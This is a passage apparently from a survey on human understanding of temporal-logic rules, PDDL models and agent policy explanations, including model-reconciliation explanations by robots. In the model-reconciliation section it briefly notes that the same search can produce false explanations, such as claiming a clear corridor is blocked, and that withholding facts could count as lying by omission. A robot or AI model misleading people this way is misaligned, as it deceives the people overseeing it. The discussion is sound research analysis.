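The games also differed, and in the earlier experiment people got no credit for recognising that a rule was invalid if they chose the wrong reason. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to answer "valid" may depend on the set-up. But it also appeared when Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study at Brown University. People had more trouble recognising that a run broke a rule than that it obeyed one.

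### Misconceptions about linear temporal logic

The Brown study concerned linear temporal logic, a simpler language that divides time into steps and uses no measured quantities. G(x) means x is true now and at every later step, F(x) means x is true now or at some later step, and X(x) means x is true at the next step. x U y ("x until y") means y is true now or at some later step, and x is true at every step before then.

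*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some of the logic, noticed. The researchers collected questions and typical errors from a class of 90 students, then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and another 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating formulas into English, the 57 students got 23 per cent wrong, the researchers 15 per cent, and the 11 students 24 per cent. When translating English into formulas, the same groups got 47, 28 and 47 per cent wrong.

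Many of the errors come from everyday English. "The robot waits until the visitor arrives" can be true even if the visitor never comes, but `wait U arrive` is true only if the visitor eventually arrives. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud missed this. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G, so that a rule meant for all time applied only to the first step.

Another mistake affects rules like "the door is open at exactly one step". Many people wrote

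F(open ∧ X(G(¬open)))

where ¬ means "not". This says that at some step the door is open and that it stays shut from then on. It does not stop the door from opening and closing a dozen times beforehand. The correct formula, (¬open) U (open ∧ X(G(¬open))), adds that the door was shut at every earlier step. Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a published robotics paper.

Even their catalogue of errors seems to contain a mistake. It lists F(x) as a wrong answer where the correct one is (¬x) U x, but the two formulas are equivalent, because if x is ever true, there is a first step at which it is true, and x is false at every step before that.

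Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, separates the tasks more clearly. Some groups worked with a version of the logic for runs that end. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Does this run obey the formula? | Describe the formula in English | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
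| UK students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students before a lecture on the logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same US course after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

In every row, checking a single run was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the rows don't show whether students or researchers did better.

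*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that turns the catalogued misconceptions into multiple-choice questions. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong. Misunderstandings about where G applies were again the most common. The 23 per cent is not a general error rate, because the tutor deliberately offers tempting wrong answers and gives people more questions on their weak points. The results do suggest that the misconceptions also occur outside the original classes.

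### Rules in restricted English

Since people prefer words to symbols, one might replace the formulas with English sentences that have fixed meanings. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, tested HanforPL, a language of this kind that engineers use to write requirements for systems such as cars. A typical requirement is "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", which the system has to meet at all times. Participants answered 68 yes-or-no questions, comparing each of 17 sentence patterns with four diagrams of when R and S were true and saying whether the requirement was met.

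Henkel and colleagues analysed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. The 26 with no training in HanforPL got 75 per cent right and the ten with some training got 79 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Experience with formal logic mattered much more, and its correlation with score was 0.65. Many of the questions tested phrases the researchers already suspected were hard to understand, so the averages probably understate how well people understand ordinary requirements. For "it is always the case that R holds", 99 per cent of answers were correct.

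Some phrases misled many participants. When a requirement began "once R becomes satisfied" and R was already true at the start of the diagram, only 11 to 17 per cent answered correctly. Formally, R has not *become* true, but most people treated the start as a change. Some participants also misread "if". The requirement "if the robot is moving, the light is on" allows the light to be on while the robot stands still, but 36 per cent of participants thought that an equivalent diagram violated the requirement.

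While preparing the study, Henkel and colleagues also discovered that they had given the phrase "after at most 1 second" two meanings. In "R holds after at most 1 second", R has to stay true from then on. In "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", S only has to be true for a moment. About 90 per cent of participants understood the conditional version as intended, but only 53 per cent understood the other. The ambiguity didn't affect the computer, because each pattern has its own exact definition, but participants saw only the English and reasonably expected the same words to mean the same thing.

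### Finding errors in PDDL text

In *Planning in the Wild*, Strobel and Kirsch (2014) had eight people read PDDL itself to test editing tools. All knew a little of a programming language with similar brackets, but none had used PDDL before a 30-minute tutorial. They had six minutes to find 17 errors in a 54-line file. They found 7.6 on average in plain text and 10.3 when the editor coloured correct code and left mistakes uncoloured. Two people found the colours distracting, and one of the two did worse with the colours on.

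The colouring marks missing brackets, misspelled keywords and misplaced expressions, but not a well-formed precondition that is wrong about the robot. This result is therefore more about proofreading than understanding.

Strobel and Kirsch also asked about the types of object in a domain, such as whether a Spleus can be married to a Schlok. They used invented words so that participants could not guess the answers. An automatically drawn diagram of the types nearly halved the time people needed on four of the five questions. The other question also required reading the actions, and most participants lost time on it because they assumed the diagram would be enough. The study had only eight participants, but it hints that a clear diagram of part of a model can discourage people from reading the rest.

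### How far the results apply to action schemas

A defender of readable planning models could fairly object that validating a temporal rule is much harder than reading a schema. A person validating the rule about the visitor has to consider every run it permits, whereas applying `open-door` means checking that four facts are in a list, then removing one and adding another. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that validation is particularly demanding. The Brown results also support the objection, since people were much better at checking one run than at explaining a whole formula. The scores of 45 and 65 per cent are therefore not estimates of how well people would read a schema.

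However, people misunderstood "if", "until" and "becomes" even when they had only one run to check. Schemas also contain conditions, and someone who reverses an "if" might see the open door and conclude that the robot must have the key, although a caretaker could have opened it. Siu and colleagues also describe a study of students reading Z, another specification language. The students interpreted 89 per cent of symbols correctly, but only 79 per cent of logical implications and 63 per cent of incomplete operations.

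PDDL may suit people better than temporal logic in one respect. In the experiments by Greenman and colleagues, some students assumed that anything a formula did not mention would stay the same. That assumption is wrong in linear temporal logic, where an unmentioned fact may change at any step, but it is correct in PDDL, which inherited the convention from STRIPS.

The objection is strongest for stating what a single action does, which is only one of the four reading tasks. Whether the corridor robot can ever shut itself out depends on every possible sequence of actions. If four actions are available at each step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten steps. The experiments on signal temporal logic are fairly close to this kind of task, and they give little reason to trust a reader who has looked through the schemas and found no problem. Participants in those experiments checked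 rules about simple things, such as where a piece is on a grid. A model with learned predicates called p1 to p5 would presumably be harder to check.

Researchers could easily test the gap between the two tasks directly by asking the same volunteers which facts are true after `open-door` and then, given the whole model, whether the robot can lock itself out. None of the experiments described here included either question, so they don't show how large the gap is.

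Designers could reduce the amount of reading instead of improving the notation. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs beside a rule, or asking people which of several rules is valid. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find runs that only just satisfy the rule. The person would then judge one run at a time, which is the task the Brown participants did best. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) describes a related experiment on packing boxes, in which 35 people responded to behaviour generated from specifications. The experiment tests whether a specification captures what a person wants, which does not depend on whether that person can read it.

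For the corridor robot, a planner could search the model for a sequence that leaves the robot locked out and show it to the owner, but somebody would first have to think of lockouts as a problem. If nobody had thought about the fire door, the owner would have to notice the door standing open in one of the examples.

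## Experiments in which people predict an agent from its description

People handled temporal rules best when they had only one run to judge. Predicting an agent should be similarly easy, because the reader starts from a known situation and works out what comes next. Researchers have tested people's predictions using written descriptions of an agent's capabilities, decision trees and short explanations. They have also measured speed, preference, trust and success at a task, and the results often differ between these measures.

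### Keystrokes and capabilities

After describing what an agent can do in the Zelda game, Verma and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help people. They recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned 54 to each of two groups. One group read what each key does, while the other read descriptions of the agent's six capabilities, including `c4`, which amounts to defeating Ganon. The researchers excluded everyone who gave the wrong answer to a survey question that contained its own answer, leaving 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group.

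Everyone then answered the same five questions. Each showed one picture of the game at the start and another at the end, and people chose which of five options would get Link from the first to the second. The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and gave more correct answers, but Verma and colleagues describe significance tests only for the times.

However, the two groups chose among different options. In a sample question, each keystroke option lists more than ten key presses, while a single capability, such as going to the key, replaces a series of presses. People in the keystroke group had to trace the route cell by cell. They also had to remember which way Link was facing, because pressing W when he faces left only turns him upwards. The capabilities contain no predicate for direction, so the other group could ignore it. A few high-level actions are quicker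 to check than a long list of small steps in any notation, so the experiment mainly compares levels of description.

The experiment also doesn't test whether people can read PDDL, because a template turned each predicate into an English sentence. For example, `(alive ?monster)` became "The monster is not defeated". Before the five questions, people chose a short summary for each description, and the survey used that summary to refer to the capability afterward. Someone who chose "defeat Ganon" may never have looked at the preconditions and effects again. A third group that saw only the short summaries would have shown how much the learned preconditions and effects contribute.

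Choosing the summaries also tested how well people understood the descriptions. There were eight summaries for the six capabilities, and all 43 people matched four of the capabilities correctly. For going next to the door, 91 per cent were right and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84 per cent were right and the rest chose "break key", perhaps because the key disappears from its cell either way. These are good results, but people had just read the rules of the game, which mention defeating Ganon, getting the key and entering the door, so they could have guessed some of the answers from the rules alone.

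### Reasons for a failed move

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their explanations, which use the user's own concepts, on 100 students. They measured preference and understanding in separate studies.

In the preference study, each student saw a plan, an alternative that failed or cost more, and two explanations of what was wrong with the alternative, then chose the more useful explanation. When a move had failed, one explanation named the missing condition and the other only showed the state and reported that the move was impossible there. Nineteen of 20 students preferred the named condition. When the alternative cost too much, one explanation related the cost to concepts, such as standing on a pink cell, and the other listed the exact cost of each step. According to the paper's main results, 16 of 20 students preferred the explanation that used concepts, but the appendix gives 14. If students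 chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a preference is weaker if the appendix is correct.

Sreedharan and colleagues thought that students might prefer the simpler explanations because they were shorter. But for failed moves, the simple explanation gave no reason for the failure, which made it a weak alternative. Students rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, with averages of 3.5 for failures and 3.2 for costs on a scale from 1 to 5. A few wanted to know more about the game, such as which moves would have been possible.

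In the study of understanding, all the students first learned the same five concepts and took a quiz on them. They then played the version of Sokoban in which a switch must be on before the player can push the box. Whenever they tried a move without meeting its preconditions, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The explanation was the name of the missing concept for one group and an importance map of the screen for the other. The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who did not report looking at the explanation.

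| Explanation | People | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Importance map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The maps highlighted the switch, but a highlight cannot show whether the switch should be on or off. A player given the missing concept is practically told what to do next. The experiment shows that people learn a rule of the game faster from a named condition than from a highlighted picture. It does not show that people can predict the agent, since they never had to. A player who understands the switch might still not know which way the agent would push the box.

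### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested prediction directly. Their 231 participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car followed a decision tree three levels deep, and each person saw this policy in one of four formats:

- the tree itself;
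- text that a template generated from the tree;
- a simplified version of the text, with indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

All four contain the same information and describe the policy that actually drives the car, so any difference between the groups comes from the format.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. Afterwards they repeated the task with the explanation in front of them. They also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted into a number c from 0.2 to 1. With δ = 1 for a correct answer and δ = −1 for a wrong one, a person's score is

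score = (sum of c × δ with the explanation) − (sum of c × δ without it).

Suppose someone gets a clip wrong with a confidence of 0.6, then gets it right with a confidence of 0.8. That clip adds 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 to the score. An explanation that only made people more confident in wrong answers would lower the score.

People given the tree got about 1.3 more of the four clips right than those given the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those given the basic text, after adjusting for how well people had predicted without an explanation. People given the tree or the program had higher confidence-weighted scores than those given the simplified text. A tree may be easier to use than a paragraph because the reader can follow one path and ignore the rest, instead of having to find the sentences that apply.

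In their ratings, however, people judged the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any of the other formats, and one person called it "functionally useless" for the task. The format did not significantly affect trust.

Computing experience affected both predictions and ratings. The less experience people had, the better the simplified text did relative to the tree and the program, but this does not establish that beginners predict better from text than from a tree. The comparison is also less precise because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience.

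Some participants saw an opening video in which the car crossed a finish line, and others saw one in which it crashed. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent, meaning that they found the idea of using it less pleasant or less wise. They did not predict its behaviour any worse or rate it as less useful or harder to use. The crash may also have reduced trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test. Attitude ratings can therefore depend on how one short drive ended, even when the explanation and the policy are the same.

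### Reading a teammate's policy while working

In all these studies except the Sokoban game, people only read and answered questions. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who also had a task to do. In the building game Minecraft, a person and a software robot work together on a house of 89 pieces. The robot gathers materials and makes some of the parts, but only the person can build. The robot uses two decision trees with four leaves each. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses that inference to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote these trees by hand as stand-ins for learned ones.

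In their first experiment, 48 people only watched. Each saw three episodes of about ten minutes: one without an explanation, one with a short phrase about the robot's current decision, and one with both trees on the screen and the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the display went blank and people answered questions about three things:

- what was happening at that moment;
- how the robot makes its decisions;
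- what it would do next, what it would do if the situation were different, and what would lead it to take a more helpful action.

The last group of questions closely resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward and counterfactual simulation. The explanations helped people answer the questions that required an understanding of the robot, but made no significant difference to what people noticed about the current situation, which they could already see on the screen.

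In a second experiment, people built the house with the robot. Novices did better with an explanation, but the more detailed kind could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations. Paleja and colleagues conclude that experts lose more by paying attention to the explanation than they gain by understanding the robot better. So a tree that helps an observer predict the robot can still slow down someone who is working with the robot.

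A person who can read a teammate's policy might also want to change it. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the kitchen game Overcooked. A person put ingredients on a counter in the middle of the kitchen for a trained agent to pick up. The agent had not learned to work this way and stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining game, so the team scored nothing. When the person instead fetched and carried everything alone, as the agent did, the team scored 40.

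The researchers therefore trained agents whose policies are decision trees and built an editor that lets people change the trees between rounds. To keep the trees short, they used inputs such as what each cook is holding, and actions such as "get an onion". A program also removes branches that can never apply. For example, if a pot holds at most three onions, the program can remove a test for a fourth. Unlike Ringer and Tokic's pruning, this does not change the agent's behaviour. However, each leaf gives probabilities for several actions instead of a single action. If a leaf gives "get an onion" a probability of 0.7, even a perfect reader will predict the next action correctly only 70 per cent of the time.

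Fifty people each played several rounds with one kind of agent. Those who could edit the agent's tree did better than those who could only read it. But teams with unreadable neural networks did better than teams with trees, and every team did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for working together. In one of the game's kitchens, two programmed cooks score 408 when they share ingredients and 306 when they work separately.

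These results do not show that reading the tree was useless. A team's score depends on both how well the person understands the agent and how well the agent cooks, and the researchers found the networks easier to train. An experiment could separate these two factors by giving every participant the same tree-based agent and showing the tree to only half of them.

### Asking questions about a plan

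*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) compared two ways for people to question a planner. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon for a parent and two children. They could choose from 19 activities worth one to three points each, such as homework, a violin lesson or a drink with friends. The activities are worth 37 points in total, but the family has one car and limited time, so the best feasible combination is worth 27. Participants selected activities to require, and the planner checked whether a plan could include them all. Each participant's bonus depended on their best result.

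The explanations rely on conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though leaving out any one of them makes the others achievable. A correction is a set of goals the person can give up to make the rest achievable, without giving up any goal unnecessarily. Every correction therefore contains at least one goal from each conflict. Suppose the only conflicts are between the children's match and cooking dinner, and between the match and shopping. The person can give up either the match or both dinner and shopping. The real task had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

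One group of 65 people chose from a fixed list of questions, such as why the plan does not include an activity, and received answers in fixed wording. The other 66 people typed questions in their own words or clicked on suggested ones. The language model GPT-4.1-mini translated their questions for the planning software and turned the results into ordinary English. The same software worked out the conflicts for both groups. The language model had no access to the activities' point values, so it could not solve the task for anyone.

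| Measure | Fixed questions and answers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 points | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Compared with the group given fixed questions, the group using the language model rated the explanations significantly higher for helping to improve the plan and for making the task easier, but produced plans that were hardly any better. Individual results varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 points in favour of the fixed questions to 1.8 points in favour of the language model.

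The language-model group asked fewer questions but did not necessarily receive less information, because a question such as "Can I add any other activity?" makes the software check every remaining activity. The group's 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 checks. Within this group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The other group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversational version helps people who use it a lot, but motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

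The higher ratings may not be due to free conversation either, because the program had suggested about 62 per cent of the questions in the language-model group, while the other group got no suggestions. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate, so the ratings could partly reflect fluent summaries that left out something important.

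### Whether people like what helps them

The experiments give little evidence that people prefer the explanations that help them most. If they did, researchers could skip the prediction tests and collect ratings, which takes little effort.

| Experiment | What helped more | What people rated higher or preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving, Tambwekar and Gombolay | The tree, for prediction | The simplified text |
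| Afternoon planning, Fouilhé and colleagues | No significant difference in points | The language model |
| Atari and Sokoban, Sreedharan and colleagues | The missing concept, for solving a game | The missing concept |

The agreement in the last row is weaker than it looks because the two studies involved different students and compared the missing concept with different alternatives, an importance map in one and a bare report of failure in the other.

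*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which studied agents that divide tasks among themselves, found a similar gap between people's ratings and their results. Twenty people answered questions about how the agents coordinate, using either a new kind of summary or a separate flowchart for each agent. They answered more accurately with the summary but showed only a limited preference for it, even though they saw their accuracy before giving their ratings. The researchers suggest that people's familiarity with flowcharts may explain this.

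*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting a positive correlation between performance and how favourably people described their AI teammates. But this correlation doesn't show that people like explanations that make a teammate's next move easier to predict.

Most of these comparisons are also between group averages. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, the format with the best ratings was not the one with the best predictions, but among the people who read the tree, those who liked it most might still have predicted best. To find out, researchers need to collect ratings and predictions from the same people about the same explanation and report how the two are related. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable set-up, in which observers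 of two simulated rescue agents judge whether a text explanation is reasonable and helpful, and also predict the agent's next move.

Experiments that ask people to predict an agent from its description must score their answers against what the agent itself does. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a decision tree and several situations from Ms. Pac-Man, asked which action the tree would choose, and scored the answers against the tree's output. That measures whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they could predict the network it was copied from.

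## Robots that explain their plans to people

In most of those experiments, everyone in a group received the same description, whatever they already knew. A robot could instead tell each person only what that person is missing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, criticise planners that justify their decisions only in terms of their own model, calling this a "soliloquy". They propose model reconciliation, in which the robot keeps two symbolic models, its own and an estimate of the person's, and explains a plan by correcting the second.

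### Correcting the person's model

Suppose the corridor robot has to take a parcel to a meeting room, and there are three routes.

| Route | Time | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 minutes | Boxes block the way | Clear |
| Basement | 5 minutes | Door unlocked, lift broken | Door locked, lift working |
| Courtyard | 6 minutes | Clear | Clear |

The robot goes through the courtyard, the only open route in its own model. The person expects it to use the main corridor and thinks the robot is wasting two minutes.

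Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If H is the robot's estimate of the person's model, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E).

In the person's uncorrected model, the courtyard plan has a cost of 6 and the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 4. Once the person knows that boxes block the main corridor, the lowest cost rises to 6, because the person still thinks that the basement door is locked. The robot therefore mentions the boxes and leaves out the other two differences. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation.

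To find an explanation, a program starts from the person's model, H, and changes one fact at a time to match the robot's model. After each change, it tests whether the robot's plan is now the best one, which means solving a planning problem. Three differences between the models give 2³ = 8 possible models, but 20 give more than a million, so the program first tries corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the person expects.

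The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they hear that the basement door is unlocked, they will expect the robot to take the five-minute route, because they still think the lift works. The robot could have prevented this by mentioning both the boxes and the lift. After those two corrections, no other true fact about the building can make the courtyard plan look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic. In this example, the shortest explanation contains one correction, the shortest monotonic one contains two, and the full list of differences contains three.

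Corrections can also concern action schemas. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the plan is missing a step. The shortest monotonic explanation avoids this by using two other facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

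The method assumes that the robot has the person's model in PDDL and that the person can find the best plan as reliably as the planner does. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people are not perfectly rational, but report that the explanations are still useful in many cases. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) sets a weaker goal, in which an explanation must reduce the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the plan the person expects, but need not eliminate it. Both versions also need a shared vocabulary, because a correction about the lift is useless to someone who doesn't know which lift it refers to.

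### How people give and use corrections

In a second paper also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method with students. The setting was a search-and-rescue mission in a building where rubble had blocked some paths and new ones had opened. The robot inside had an up-to-date map and its human commander outside had an old one.

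In the first experiment, people played the role of the robot. They saw both maps and a plan, and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that the plan would work and was the best available. Each person did this for 12 plans. In one group of 12, most explanations listed every difference between the maps. A second group of ten was told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimally complete ones.

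Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally compute such explanations. It shows that people can do so when asked, but the first group, which was not asked to, preferred to give everything. The researchers suggest this was because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time. Participants were also more convinced that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes in their own words, and some compared the costs of different routes. Others left out facts that the commander could work out by watching, such as that a corridor was clear because the robot had just driven through it.

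In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander on the same 12 maps. They saw a plan drawn on the old map and could ask for an explanation. They then decided whether the plan was the best possible or merely workable, or skipped the map without penalty. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation was the shortest complete one, the full list of differences, or a partial one that did not always prove the plan was the best.

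Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the right decision. But after a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the plan was the best possible, so someone who treated any complete-looking explanation as proof of a good plan would have been right every time. The partial explanations were a better test. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), they showed only that the plan would work, and people generally noticed the difference. Most participants found the explanations helpful and strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The experiment had no group without access to explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations improved people's decisions.

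A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that already looks best to the person, even if it is actually worse. The experiment included some of these plans and some compromises.

| Type of plan | Average number of corrections needed | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the person's model | 0 | 16 |

The averages come from different sets of maps, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged this, because a right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one and an explanation deducted only 5. Asking raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. Chakraborti and colleagues also point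 out that people find it hard to work out the best route, even on a map they know.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites map studies of this kind as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. These studies show that people can use corrections to a map, but corrections to an action schema may be harder to use, because a person has to work out how a new precondition affects every plan that contains the action.

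### When the robot misjudges what a person knows

The robot's estimate of the person's model can be wrong in several ways. If the robot wrongly assumes that the person knows about the boxes, it gives no explanation, and the person still thinks the detour is a waste of time. If the robot explains the boxes to someone who already knows about them, the explanation is redundant, which Sreedharan and colleagues expect to be annoying and possibly harmful to trust. The robot may also be unaware of another mistaken belief. For example, a person who has wrongly heard that the basement door is unlocked will learn about the boxes and then ask why the robot isn't using the basement.

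In all three cases, whatever the robot tells the person is true according to its own model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that the estimate only helps the robot filter what is relevant to the user. A wrong estimate therefore leads to missing or superfluous information, not false information. The survey also cites work that drops the requirement that corrections be true. The same search can then produce false explanations, such as a claim that boxes block a clear corridor.

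A mistake in the robot's own model is more dangerous. If its sensors register a glass door as a wall, the robot will "correct" a person who was right. Its explanation can still count as successful, because the definition requires only that the plan be the best one in the person's updated model.

Sreedharan and colleagues handle an uncertain estimate of the person's model by giving each doubtful belief a probability. With k doubtful beliefs, the person may have any of 2ᵏ models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose the robot knows that the person thinks the lift works. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person thinking the main corridor is clear and, independently, 0.2 to the person thinking the basement door is unlocked.

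| What the robot mentions | When the plan then looks best | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The person knows about the boxes and thinks the basement door is locked | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| The boxes | The person thinks the basement door is locked | 0.8 |
| The boxes and the broken lift | Always | 1 |

An explanation with a robustness of 1 works for every model the person might have, but it may include things they already know. In a search-and-rescue example by Sreedharan and colleagues, the commander could have any of 16 models. The explanation that works for all of them makes three corrections, one of which is unnecessary for the commander's actual model.

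The robot could also ask questions before it explains anything. In the same example, it asks whether the commander knows that one path has collapsed. If she does, the plan is the best one in every model she might still have, and the robot explains nothing further. Sreedharan and colleagues note that this exploits gaps in what the person knows and could count as lying by omission. The commander may accept the plan and still be wrong about another path, which could matter when she sends in the next team.

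*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) points out that covering many possible models takes either a lot of questions or a lot of information. Its program instead learns from other people's reactions to predict how an explanation will affect an observer, which works only if the new user thinks much like those people. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assigns probabilities to the person's beliefs but treats the agent's own knowledge as the truth, so it does not cover the glass door case.

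*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a system that compares sensor records with a person's written report when someone else takes over their task. It marks each fact as confirmed by both, present in only one, or in conflict, and then writes a summary of the current situation. This could reveal a conflict about the main corridor, but the system does not estimate anyone's beliefs, so the summary may repeat a lot that its reader already knows.

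Chakraborti and colleagues deliberately limited their 2018 experiments to known models, so the program had the exact map that each participant saw. The experiments therefore do not show how people react when the program's estimate of their map is wrong. An experiment could test this by giving the program a slightly wrong copy of the participant's map and measuring how often people accept a bad plan or reject a good one.

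### Which part of the plan to mention first

A robot can also use its estimate of the listener's beliefs to choose a useful order for describing its plan. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, consider an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse corridor and asks what it is doing. Most earlier systems would describe the plan from the first action to the last, even though the first action is often something the robot would do whatever its goal, such as driving to the central corridor.

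Their program prioritizes actions that distinguish the robot's real plan from the others the operator might have in mind. If the operator considers four plans equally likely, a statement that fits n of them provides log₂(4/n) bits of information. "I will go to the central corridor" fits all four, so it provides no information. If only one plan includes picking up a red circle, mentioning that action provides two bits, which is enough to identify the plan. The program gets the possible plans from PDDL models of the robot and of the operator's beliefs about it.

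Persiani and Hellström first compared three orders for presenting a plan's actions, using computer tests on standard planning domains with four possible goals in each test. Over the first tenth of the actions presented, starting from the end of the plan was about as informative as their method, because the last actions usually achieve the goal. Starting from the beginning was the least informative.

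They then tested the orders on ten people, using 12 warehouse scenarios shown on a screen. In each scenario, the robot had to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of them it also had to recharge. The participants could see the layout but did not know the robot's goal. At each step, they read one more statement and either chose one of three possible goals or answered that they did not know.

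With the informative order, 85 per cent of answers were correct after 20 per cent of the plan, or about two actions. Reaching the same level took about half the plan with the reverse order and almost all of it with the normal order. Participants gave their first correct answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with the normal order (p = 0.0014) or the reverse order (p = 0.04).

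The advantage over the normal order is convincing even with ten people, but the experiment's design nearly guaranteed it. The goal consisted of two objects and a door, and in the printed example the first three statements are that the robot will grab a red circle, grab a blue cube and leave by the bottom door. A robot that stated only its goal would presumably do at least as well, but the experiment did not include one. Someone standing in the corridor may care more about where the robot will drive next, and the normal order could be better for that.

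### Short answers about when a controller acts

These methods need a symbolic model of the robot, but many robots run on controllers that have none. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) generate answers from a record of what the controller does. People first name the controller's actions and supply named predicates with grounding functions. The program then observes which action the controller takes in which states, and answers questions such as "When do you open the door?"

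To answer this question, it collects the states in which the controller opens the door, describes each with the predicates, and looks for the shortest logical description that fits these states and excludes the others. Suppose the corridor robot opens the door in two recorded situations:

- it holds the key, it is near the door, and the light is on;
- it holds the key, it is near the door, and the light is off.

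The two descriptions differ only in the state of the light, so the program can merge them into "holding the key and near the door". The standard procedure for this, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, keeps merging descriptions that differ in one fact and then selects the fewest that cover every case. Each remaining description fills a template to produce a sentence such as "I open the door when I am holding the key and near the door."

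To explain why the robot did not take an action, the program compares the robot's current state with the states in which the controller takes that action. If the robot is near the door without the key and a person asks why it did not open the door, the program answers that the robot is not holding the key. This resembles the explanations for failed moves in Montezuma's Revenge, but it describes when the controller opens the door, not what would happen if the robot tried to open it without the key.

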